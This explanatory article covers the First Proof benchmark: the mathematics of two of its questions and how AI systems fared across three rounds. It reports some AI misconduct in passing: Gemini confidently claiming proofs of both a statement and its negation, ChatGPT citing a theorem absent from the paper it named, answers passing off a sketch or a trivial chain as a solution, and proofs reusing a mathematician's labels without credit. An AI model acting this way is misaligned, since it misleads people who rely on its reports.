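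If all the particles have the same label, each frequency is proportional to the product of the factors xᵢ − tᵛ/tⁿ⁻¹ over the occupied sites i, where v is the number of empty sites before site i. These frequencies depend on t, unlike those in the ordinary process. Ben Dali and Williams also find the probability that site 1 holds a particle of any given species.

The analogy with ordinary Macdonald polynomials does not extend directly to the ASEP. Extending it would require setting every x to 1, where the interpolation polynomials can be negative. The interpolation polynomials also lack the rotational symmetry of ASEP polynomials, and Ben Dali and Williams leave open which equations should replace that symmetry.

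### What "nontrivial" excludes

A Markov chain with any chosen stationary distribution is easy to build with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a random move and accepts it if the new state is more probable under the target distribution. Otherwise, it accepts the move with probability equal to the new state's target probability divided by the current state's.

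In the two-site example, the target probabilities are 1/4 for (2,0) and 3/4 for (0,2). The algorithm always accepts a move from (2,0) to (0,2) and accepts the reverse move with probability 1/3. The flows in the two directions are equal because 1/4 × 1 = 3/4 × 1/3. The same method would work for any two positive numbers, so we learn nothing about the polynomials from the chain.

Williams therefore required a nontrivial chain, meaning one whose transition probabilities "should not be described using the polynomials" F*. In Ben Dali and Williams's chain, the rules involve only simple fractions in t and the x's, and the polynomials appear in the chain's long-run probabilities.

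### Two ways of avoiding the problem

The best answer in the organisers' tests was the Metropolis–Hastings chain, which Williams rejects as trivial in the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published. The question's wording excluded this answer because the algorithm uses F* to decide which moves to accept.

Some runs replaced F* with its signed multiline queue formula. This version arguably fits the condition as written slightly better, since it doesn't name the polynomials. But the formula computes the same polynomials, so the answer is still built into the chain.

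Drawing an exact line between trivial and nontrivial chains is harder. In the two-site case, Ben Dali and Williams's chain moves to (2,0) with probability 1/4 from either state, which is the target probability of (2,0). Their chain is nontrivial because of how its rules describe the moves, so a condition that excluded trivial chains by their numerical transition probabilities alone would have excluded theirs in this case too. A stricter wording could have asked for each transition probability as a sum of products of simple factors, with one factor for each label that a particle passes or displaces.

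The question also omits the range of the parameters. With t = 1/2, x₁ = 3/2 and x₂ = 4, the formula gives (2,0) a probability of −1/5, so no chain can have that distribution. The published solution states the conditions on t and the x's.

Another common response was to replace the interpolation polynomials with the ordinary ones and give the t-Push TASEP as the answer. The AI agents in Corneli's experiment did this, citing the theorem of Ayyer and colleagues. That theorem is correct, but for the two-site example it gives frequencies of 3/7 and 4/7 instead of 1/4 and 3/4.

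Ben Dali and Williams had said in their October 2025 paper that they would extend the t-Push TASEP theorem to interpolation polynomials, using the layered structure of signed multiline queues. The paper did not contain the chain, but a reader could infer from it that the answer was probably yes and see where to look for a proof. The runs that used the signed multiline queue formula had the paper's main result, but they used it only to calculate the target probabilities.

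## Question 8: smoothing surfaces built from flat Lagrangian pieces (Mohammed Abouzaid)

Mohammed Abouzaid considered surfaces built from flat polygons in four-dimensional space, each satisfying a condition from classical mechanics. He asked whether, when exactly four polygons meet at every vertex, one can always round off the edges and vertices without breaking the condition, and he proved that one can. Rounding a single vertex takes only a little linear algebra, but making the rounded pieces fit together is harder.

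### Positions, momenta and Lagrangian surfaces

A particle moving in a plane has two position coordinates, q₁ and q₂, and two momentum coordinates, p₁ and p₂. Each possible state of the particle is therefore a point in four-dimensional space. Symplectic geometry studies such spaces with the symplectic form ω, which assigns a number to any two vectors v and w:

ω(v, w) = p₁q₁′ − q₁p₁′ + p₂q₂′ − q₂p₂′,

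where the coordinates of w have primes. The first two terms give the signed area of the parallelogram spanned by v and w after projection to the p₁q₁-plane. The last two do the same for the p₂q₂-plane.

A plane is Lagrangian if ω is zero for every pair of vectors in it. The q₁q₂-plane is Lagrangian because it projects to a line in both the p₁q₁-plane and the p₂q₂-plane, and a line has no area. The p₁q₁-plane is not Lagrangian. A curved surface is Lagrangian if all its tangent planes are. For example, if F(q₁, q₂) is a smooth function, setting p₁ and p₂ equal to its two partial derivatives gives a Lagrangian surface, the graph of the derivative of F.

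A Hamiltonian isotopy moves a surface according to the equations of motion from mechanics, with any smooth function as the energy. These motions preserve ω, so a Lagrangian surface stays Lagrangian. They also preserve certain areas. For example, every smooth curve in the pq-plane is Lagrangian, but no Hamiltonian isotopy can shrink a circle, because the enclosed area must stay the same.

### What a smoothing must achieve

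A polyhedral Lagrangian surface consists of finitely many flat polygons, each in a Lagrangian plane, that fit together without crossing. Alfieri and Novak (2026), in *Research Report*, describe a simple example built from two polygons, one in the p₁q₁-plane and one in the p₂q₂-plane. The surface is the set of all pairs of points with one point on each polygon's outline. If both polygons are squares, it is a torus with 16 faces and 16 vertices, and four faces meet at each vertex.

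A Lagrangian smoothing of a polyhedral surface K is a family of smooth Lagrangian surfaces K_t, for t between 0 and 1, that approach K as t goes to zero. A Hamiltonian isotopy must connect the smooth surfaces, and the surface must not tear or cross itself as it approaches K. For the torus made from two squares, we can round the corners of each square. Each rounded square must enclose the same area as the original, so its outline must bulge slightly to replace the area lost at the corners.

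### Why four faces matter

The positive p-axis and the positive q-axis form a right-angled corner in the pq-plane. The branch of the hyperbola pq = ε with p and q positive is a smooth curve that approaches this corner as ε goes to zero.

The product of two such corners, one in the p₁q₁-plane and one in the p₂q₂-plane, is a vertex with four Lagrangian faces. The product of the hyperbolas p₁q₁ = ε and p₂q₂ = ε smooths the vertex. This surface is Lagrangian because, for positive q₁ and q₂, it is the graph of the derivative of ε(ln q₁ + ln q₂).

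Apart from one harmless exception, every four-face vertex that is not flat becomes this model after a linear change of coordinates that preserves ω. Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the directions of the edges, in order round the vertex. Neighbouring directions lie in a common Lagrangian face, so ω is zero on each neighbouring pair, and only ω(e₁, e₃) and ω(e₂, e₄) can be nonzero. Suppose the four directions are linearly independent. If ω(e₁, e₃) were zero, ω(e₁, v) would be zero for every vector v, which is impossible because e₁ is nonzero. Likewise, ω(e₂, e₄) cannot be zero. After rescaling the directions and reordering each pair if necessary, both numbers equal 1, and the two pairs can serve as the axes of the two planes.

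The exception is a vertex where two opposite edges form a straight line. The surface there is a straight fold, and the vertex is unnecessary. Abouzaid's lemma misses this case, but OpenAI's submitted proof handles it by removing the vertex from the description of the surface.

If a vertex has three faces, every two of its edges are neighbours, so ω is zero on the whole space the edges span. That space must then be a plane, so the vertex is flat.

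**Five faces.** Some vertices with five faces cannot be smoothed in the same way. Take edges in these directions, with coordinates in the order (q₁, q₂, p₁, p₂):

- (0, 0, 1, 0)
- (0, 0, 0, 1)
- (1, 0, 0, 0)
- (−1, 1, 0, 0)
- (0, −1, −1, −1)

ω is zero for each neighbouring pair, including the last and the first, so all five faces are Lagrangian. Any four of the directions are independent, so the faces meet only where they should.

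The obstruction comes from how the tangent plane turns as we go round the vertex. It turns at each edge, in a direction given by the sign of ω for the edges on either side. At a four-face vertex, two signs are positive and two are negative, so the turns cancel, but here all five are positive, so the turns add up. The Maslov index measures this total, and it must be zero on a smooth Lagrangian disc because we can shrink the loop to a point. So no such disc can replace the vertex and join smoothly onto the rounded edges around it. *Rationally Convex Domains and Singular Lagrangian Surfaces in ℂ²* (2014) describes a cone with the same total turning, but without flat faces, as a building block for more complicated singularities.

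When six or more faces meet at a vertex, knots may cause a further problem. A small sphere around the vertex meets the surface in a closed curve with one arc for each face. Alfieri and Novak point out that this curve can be knotted only if it has at least six arcs, and that some knots, such as the trefoil, do not bound any smooth disc in the ball enclosed by the sphere.

### Turning surfaces into functions

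Along an edge, the surface looks like a corner times a straight line, so a hyperbola times a line smooths it. Every vertex and every edge therefore has a smoothing in its own coordinates. But the coordinates used at the two ends of an edge usually differ by some stretching and shearing, so the rounded pieces need not match where they meet. Averaging the positions of the two pieces does not fix this, because the result is generally not Lagrangian.

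Functions are easier to average, since the graph of the derivative of any smooth function is Lagrangian. Abouzaid therefore describes each smoothing by a function. In the plane, for example, we can rotate the corner by 45° using the coordinates x = (q − p)/√2 and y = (q + p)/√2. The corner becomes the graph y = |x|, and the hyperbola becomes y = √(x² + 2ε).

The function |x| is the derivative of x|x|/2, which has a continuous first derivative but a second derivative that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A smoothing function f also has a continuous first derivative, and it makes x|x|/2 + f smooth. The graph of |x| + f′ is then a smooth curve. For a four-face vertex, the starting function is (x₁|x₁| + x₂|x₂|)/2.

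If f and g are smoothing functions and χ is a smooth weight between 0 and 1, then χf + (1 − χ)g is also a smoothing function. We can therefore use f in one region and g in another, and change gradually between them.

It is less obvious that a smoothing function can have a small derivative, which is necessary for the smooth surface to stay close to K. Multiplying f by a small number does not work, because half of f removes only half of the jump. Instead, let s be a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1 and is constant outside the interval from −1 to 1. Replace x|x|/2 by

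F(x) = ½x² s(x/ε).

The two functions agree when |x| is greater than ε. Closer to zero, the weight s(x/ε) has a slope of about 1/ε, but this slope is multiplied by x², which is at most ε². The derivative of F therefore differs from |x| by at most a constant times ε.

Abouzaid uses the same estimate near a vertex. He combines functions using a partition of unity, which is a set of smooth weights that add up to 1 at every point. Each weight is concentrated near the vertex, one of its edges or one of its faces. The weights have slopes of about 1/ε, but the functions differ by only about ε² where one weight takes over from another.

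### Dual planes along the whole surface

In the turned picture, the smoothing function moves points of the corner parallel to the line p = q. Every line parallel to this one crosses the corner exactly once. For a four-face vertex, the Lagrangian plane given by p₁ = q₁ and p₂ = q₂ replaces the line p = q. A single plane usually doesn't work for all of K, so Abouzaid chooses a Lagrangian plane L_z through each point z of the surface.

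1. Near each vertex, the planes are all parallel to the one from the local model.
2. Along an edge, the planes must change gradually from the choice at one end to the choice at the other. This is always possible because the set of allowed planes is contractible, so there is a path between any two choices.
3. The same reasoning extends the family across the faces. Near each edge, the planes stay parallel as one moves away from it into either face, so that the coordinates on the two faces join smoothly.

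Each point near K lies on exactly one of these planes. A smoothing function on K with a small enough derivative then determines a smooth Lagrangian surface near K. Abouzaid chooses such functions near every vertex, edge and face and combines them with another partition of unity. This time the weights are fixed, so the combined function has a small derivative if the separate functions and their derivatives are small.

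This gives a sequence of smooth Lagrangian surfaces that converges to K. If two of them come from smoothing functions f and g, the functions (1 − t)f + tg describe a path between them. The path is a Hamiltonian isotopy because the difference g − f is a single function on the whole surface. This also satisfies the area condition in the torus example without further adjustment. Joining the paths in order and smoothing the joins gives the required family K_t.

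### Polyhedral Lagrangians and computers

In the solution published with colleagues, Abouzaid explains that the lemma expands a short motivating discussion in a planned paper on polyhedral Lagrangian submanifolds. The theory is meant to let mathematicians use computers to explore conjectures in symplectic topology. Abouzaid does not appear to have posted the paper by early December 2026.

A computer can store a polyhedral surface as a finite list of vertex coordinates. A triangle with vertices a, b and c is Lagrangian exactly when ω(b − a, c − a) = 0, so a program can search for polyhedral Lagrangian surfaces by solving a finite system of equations. By Abouzaid's lemma, any such surface with four faces at each vertex has smooth Lagrangian surfaces arbitrarily close to it.

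Abouzaid's proof cites only two textbooks, but Jauberteau, Rollin and Tapie had already asked a more general version of the question in *Discrete geometry and isotropic surfaces* (2018). They proved that piecewise linear Lagrangian maps can approximate a smooth Lagrangian torus in four dimensions, and asked whether, conversely, every piecewise linear surface of this kind has a smooth one nearby. They wanted to simulate the movement of Lagrangian surfaces on a computer but had few polyhedral examples to start from, so they wrote a program that deforms an arbitrary mesh towards a Lagrangian one.

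They also suggested using polyhedral tori to study the conjecture, then open, that Hamiltonian isotopy can move every Lagrangian torus in four-dimensional space to one of two known kinds.

Rollin (2020), in *Polyhedral approximation by Lagrangian and isotropic tori*, improved the approximation so that the tangent planes are also close and an embedded torus stays embedded. Abouzaid's lemma does not cover all the surfaces these methods produce. Jauberteau and colleagues start with a grid of quadrilaterals and replace each one with the four triangular sides of a pyramid. Four triangles meet at the top of each pyramid, but eight meet at each point of the original grid. The approximations are constructed near smooth Lagrangian tori, but a computer search using such meshes could find other surfaces that are not guaranteed to have one nearby.

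Much of the basic theory is also missing. Every smooth symplectic manifold looks the same near each of its points, but Rollin notes that no corresponding theorem exists for piecewise linear ones. It was unknown whether every smooth symplectic manifold has a triangulation compatible with ω. *PL approximations of symplectic manifolds* (2021) traces the sparse literature back to an unpublished 1998 thesis in which Bernhard Gratza approximated Hamiltonian motions by piecewise linear maps that preserve ω.

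### Why the AI proofs failed at the edges

The two best answers in the organisers' tests smoothed the vertices correctly, with essentially the same linear algebra as Abouzaid, but failed to join the pieces. They put each vertex and each edge into a standard position without checking that the choices were compatible, so Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before finding the exact error.

In the answer produced with internet access, the system claimed that neighbourhoods of the edges can be chosen so that they do not overlap the neighbourhoods of the vertices. This is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. In the other answer, the system first rounded the vertices, which changed the surface near the ends of the edges, so its method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

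Other attempts had trouble with the vertices. Alfieri and Novak spent five days on the question with colleagues at the University of Georgia, using ChatGPT 5.2 to look for ideas and a second team to criticise them. They got from ChatGPT the claim that four-face vertices come in a one-parameter family, and ended with a conjecture in which a nonzero Maslov index was a possible obstruction. The change of coordinates described above removes the parameter and shows that the index is always zero. The AI agents in Corneli's experiment did find the splitting into two planar corners, and the index was zero in all 998 random examples they checked.

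One of the Georgia mathematicians, Gordana Matić, also asked Gemini to prove that the answer was yes in one conversation and that it was no in another. Gemini's responses sounded confident of a valid proof both times.

Abouzaid thought the errors in the organisers' tests could be repaired, but only through long calculations with changes of coordinates. OpenAI's proof, for example, uses a scale factor and several shear terms to relate the coordinates at a vertex to those along an edge. The scale factor can differ between the two ends of the edge, so it has to vary along it. The momentum coordinate in that direction then needs a correction to keep the surface Lagrangian. The proof also adjusts a rounded corner to satisfy the area condition. According to Feng and colleagues, experts disagreed about whether Google DeepMind's proof gave enough detail on joining the pieces.

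Abouzaid's main objection to such a repair is that it would become "extremely burdensome in any generalisation". In six dimensions, for example, the corresponding vertex is a product of three corners and has eight three-dimensional faces. Explicit formulas would have to match at vertices, along edges, and along the two-dimensional pieces where those faces meet. Averaging smoothing functions works the same way in every dimension, although one would still have to construct the family of dual planes. Abouzaid designed the proof so that experts could easily extend it to other symplectic manifolds of any dimension.

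By this standard, a correct proof of the lemma can still be of limited use to the wider theory. Abouzaid made a similar criticism of AI proofs in general, telling Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, that the correct ones "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". But persisting with long calculations can also be an advantage. Abouzaid told Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, that in the second round an AI system completed a strategy that one problem's authors had considered but found too tedious to pursue.

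## Which of the ten problems AI systems solved, and what later rounds changed

AI systems probably solved eight of the ten problems in February 2026, all except questions 1 and 3. No single system solved more than six. The organisers did not grade the attempts, so the record comes from their own tests, two companies' reports and a few later checks.

### The record for each question

The two companies are OpenAI, which ran a model it had not released, and Google DeepMind, which ran Aletheia. Aletheia is an agent that uses Google DeepMind's Gemini model to write and check proofs. In the table, "endorsed" means OpenAI thought its proof had a high chance of being correct.

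| Question | Best answer in the organisers' tests | OpenAI's model | Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Hairer) | Cited a sketch as a full proof | Not endorsed | No answer |
| 2 (Nelson) | Suitable W, but no valid V | Endorsed, then withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 (Williams) | Trivial Markov chain | Not endorsed | No answer |
| 4 (Srivastava) | No proof | Endorsed, later checked by computer | No answer |
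| 5 (Blumberg) | Correct statement, incomplete proof | Endorsed | Correct |
| 6 (Spielman) | No proof | Endorsed, later checked by computer | No answer |
| 7 (Weinberger) | Wrong proof | Not endorsed | Correct |
| 8 (Abouzaid) | Gap in joining the pieces | Not endorsed | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 (Kileel) | Correct | Endorsed | Correct |
| 10 (Kolda) | Correct, and faster than Kolda's method | Endorsed | Correct |

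OpenAI's five solutions and Aletheia's six overlap only on questions 5, 9 and 10. Williams was surprised that each system had solved several problems the other could not, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI's total could be higher, because experts were still reviewing several of its other attempts on 20 February.

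### How much people helped

In the organisers' tests, the contributors sent no follow-up messages, but they ran their questions more than once and reported on the best answers, so the two successes involved some human selection.

OpenAI's staff did more, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company was still training its model and tried successive versions on the questions. An early version solved questions 9 and 10. Later ones solved question 6 and, two days after that, question 4. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After experts commented on a proof, staff sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify it. They also passed proofs between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some questions they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called this a "fast sprint" and acknowledged that it was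 not a properly controlled evaluation.

Aletheia wrote its proofs without human help. Feng and colleagues pasted in the questions unchanged and never replied to the agent. They then gave each answer to Gemini with a fixed prompt to reject it, repair it or write it up for publication. Gemini rejected an answer to question 3.

People did choose the better answer to each question from two versions of Aletheia, which used different base models. One version solved questions 2, 5, 9 and 10, and the other solved 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so together they solved six. Feng and colleagues admit that they used their expertise to choose.

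Aletheia left four of the ten problems unanswered because its designers wanted it to give no answer when it could not find a reliable proof. They did not want experts to spend their limited time reading wrong proofs. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems, so readers had to work out which ones to trust.

### Who judged the proofs

Each company arranged its own assessment. For each problem, Feng and colleagues consulted at least two academic mathematicians, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google. They counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions.

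Some early verdicts were wrong. When the organisers released the answers, the Aletheia team still guessed that its successful proof for question 7 was incorrect. Three experts had quickly approved one version's proof for question 8, but a closer reading showed that it was inadequate. The five-to-two verdict in the table is for the other version's proof.

OpenAI also relied on expert feedback and at first endorsed six proofs. It withdrew the one for question 2 after reading the organisers' comments and further analysis by other mathematicians.

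Google DeepMind and OpenAI are unlikely to have copied the released answers. Google DeepMind emailed its proofs to the organisers 52 minutes before the release, and OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight Pacific time, just as the answers came out.

The first round had no formal grading because the organisers meant it as a quick experiment. Mathematicians instead discussed the attempts on a public message board. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers then found that some submissions were nearly impossible to check. It could also be hard to tell how much of the work humans had done. Howlett reported in February that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between mathematicians and AI systems.

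The verdicts on OpenAI's proofs of questions 4 and 6 are the most secure, because an AI agent called Archon translated the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Archon completed question 6 without help and needed one human hint, about a single lemma, for question 4. People still have to confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the question, but they do not have to check the argument.

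Archon's developers chose these two questions partly because Lean's shared library already covered enough of the background. So the lack of Lean proofs for other questions is not evidence against the AI answers.

For question 7, Sun tested an automated checker on the flawed argument in Aletheia's unsuccessful answer, supplying only the argument and the missing assumption that the group is linear. The checker rejected the argument in nine of ten runs but wrongly accepted it in the other, so its approval is weaker evidence than a Lean proof.

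The later rounds used new questions. The answers to the original ten have been public since February, so running newer models on them would not be a clean test.

### How the AI proofs compared with the contributors'

**Question 2.** Aletheia chose the same W as Nelson and reached the same integral over GL_n(o). Nelson calculated the integral for a particular V, while Aletheia argued by contradiction, supposing that the integral was zero for every V obtained by translating the newvector by a matrix in GL_n(o).

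If no translate worked, then by Fourier analysis on a finite set, the newvector would have a nonzero average over a group larger than K₁(q). The larger group would leave that average unchanged, which the definition of the conductor rules out. At least one translate must therefore work. In the 5-adic example, if no translate worked, the function that equals χ on the units and 0 on the multiples of 5 would have to be constant, but it is 1 at 1 and 0 at 0.

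This proof is more elementary than Nelson's, but it does not identify V or give the size of the integral, which would matter in applications to averages of L-functions. Feng and colleagues found only imprecise citations to correct.

**Question 7.** Half of Aletheia's proof matches the one by Cappell, Weinberger and Yan. Both proofs show that the map from Y to M has degree 1 or −1, where the involution acts freely on Y but has fixed points on M.

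Aletheia then gets a contradiction by proving that the degree must be even, rather than by comparing fundamental classes modulo 2. It uses equivariant cohomology, a version of cohomology that takes account of the involution. If the degree were odd, the mod 2 equivariant cohomology of M would embed in that of Y. But localisation, a standard operation, keeps only the part that comes from fixed points. That part is nonzero for M and zero for Y, so no such embedding can exist.

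Question 7 also took by far the most computation, about ten times more than the team had seen Aletheia use before.

**Question 8.** At the vertices, Aletheia used the same linear algebra as Abouzaid. Along each edge, it gradually changed the rounded corner at one end into the rounded corner at the other. It treated position along the edge as time and used the energy of the motion to set the remaining momentum coordinate, which keeps the surface Lagrangian. Abouzaid instead averages functions, which avoids matching the corners directly.

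Three of the four specialists in symplectic geometry accepted Aletheia's proof, as did two of the three mathematicians from nearby fields. None of the seven found an error, and they disagreed only about the level of detail.

The other solved questions need only a brief comparison:

- **Question 4:** OpenAI's proof takes a significantly different route.
- **Question 5:** Aletheia used Blumberg's definition and nearly the same argument. Its other version interpreted "slice filtration" in an outdated sense and so answered a different question.
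- **Question 6:** OpenAI's proof appears to be the one that colours the vertices instead of enlarging a single set.
- **Question 9:** The correct answer in the organisers' tests used Kileel's polynomials with a different proof.
- **Question 10:** The AI answers used the same type of solver with a faster multiplication.

### The second round: outside problems and referees

In the second round, which ended in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Seventeen mathematicians, none of whom had written the first set, contributed the ten problems. Abouzaid and colleagues raised the limit on the human proofs from five pages to eight and had a referee check each proof before testing began.

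Two of the problems were in areas that the first round had covered, stochastic equations and algebraic combinatorics. The other eight added new fields:

- computability theory, which studies what computers can calculate in principle
- discrete geometry, with a problem about Möbius bands made of triangles
- discrete probability
- metric geometry, with a problem about how maps between boxes stretch areas
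- lattice theory, here meaning grids of points on which a product is defined
- combinatorial topology
- matroids, which are an abstract form of linear independence, and tropical geometry
- von Neumann algebras, which consist of operators on possibly infinite-dimensional spaces

The contributors first tried their problems on several public models, using a service that did not retain the data. They dropped two candidates because the answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the final ten. The contributors could not test ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it was not available without data retention.

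The organisers then tested four systems, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call an AI model many times to plan, write and check a proof. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus built one, ProofCouncil, and teams from UCLA and Princeton built the other two.

Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had produced it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A revision counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make it without a further check. A correct, comprehensible proof could not fail for poor writing or missing citations.

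ProofCouncil gave passing answers to six problems. It produced nothing for a seventh because of a fault in OpenAI's service, but its base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, gave an essentially flawless answer to that problem. This is why Howlett gave the best score as "six or seven". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each gave five passing answers, and the Princeton harness, which had technical faults, gave one.

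Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines results across systems, so it is not a 70% score for any one system.

The best proof, ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about a randomly driven equation, impressed the referees. It used a new approach and included a stronger intermediate result than the contributors had proved. Richard Schwartz had written the Möbius band problem as a variant of a theorem he had already published, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two of the three reused his labels without citing him.

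No system came close to solving the metric geometry problem. ChatGPT cited a paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, for a theorem almost identical to the question, but the paper contains no such theorem.

The second round removed much of the uncertainty about human help and selective reporting. Tao (2026), who was a senior member of the UCLA team, complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that most public evidence about AI and mathematics comes from people who announce successes but not failures. First Proof published all 39 answers, the referees' reports and the costs.

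The project also became less financially independent of the companies when it accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. The donations helped pay for creating the problems and assessing the answers, but not for the organisers' time.

### The third round: nine out of ten

The organisers ran the third round in early October 2026, with new problems and a 12-page limit on the human proofs. The fields ranged from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics. About 30 referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work).

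Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5, and a question left blank scored zero. A wrong proof could therefore score lower than a blank, which rewards the restraint that Aletheia's designers had aimed for.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models they used:

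| System | Main model or models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege answered only five problems and got three right. MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did without a harness, so a harness does not always help.

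When a harness did help, it was expensive. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much for two more correct answers. Both runs cost less than those in June, when ProofCouncil cost about $3,200 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Humanize's answers cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the OpenAI model the organisers had tested in February.

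Correct answers often still had inadequate citations or poor exposition. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition.

OpenAI's public models give a rough measure of progress across the three rounds. GPT-5.2 Pro solved at most two problems in the organisers' tests in February, and its successors solved five in June and seven in October. Referees confirmed the two later scores. The page limit for the human proofs also rose, from five to eight and then to 12, though a longer proof does not always mean a harder problem. Each round had only ten problems, all different from those in the other rounds, so a gain of two could partly reflect an easier set, but the rise from at most two to seven in eight months is large.

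First Proof plans a fourth round for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight systems separately from the leading commercial ones, because the gap between them is now so large that a shared set of problems reveals little about how the open-weight systems fail.
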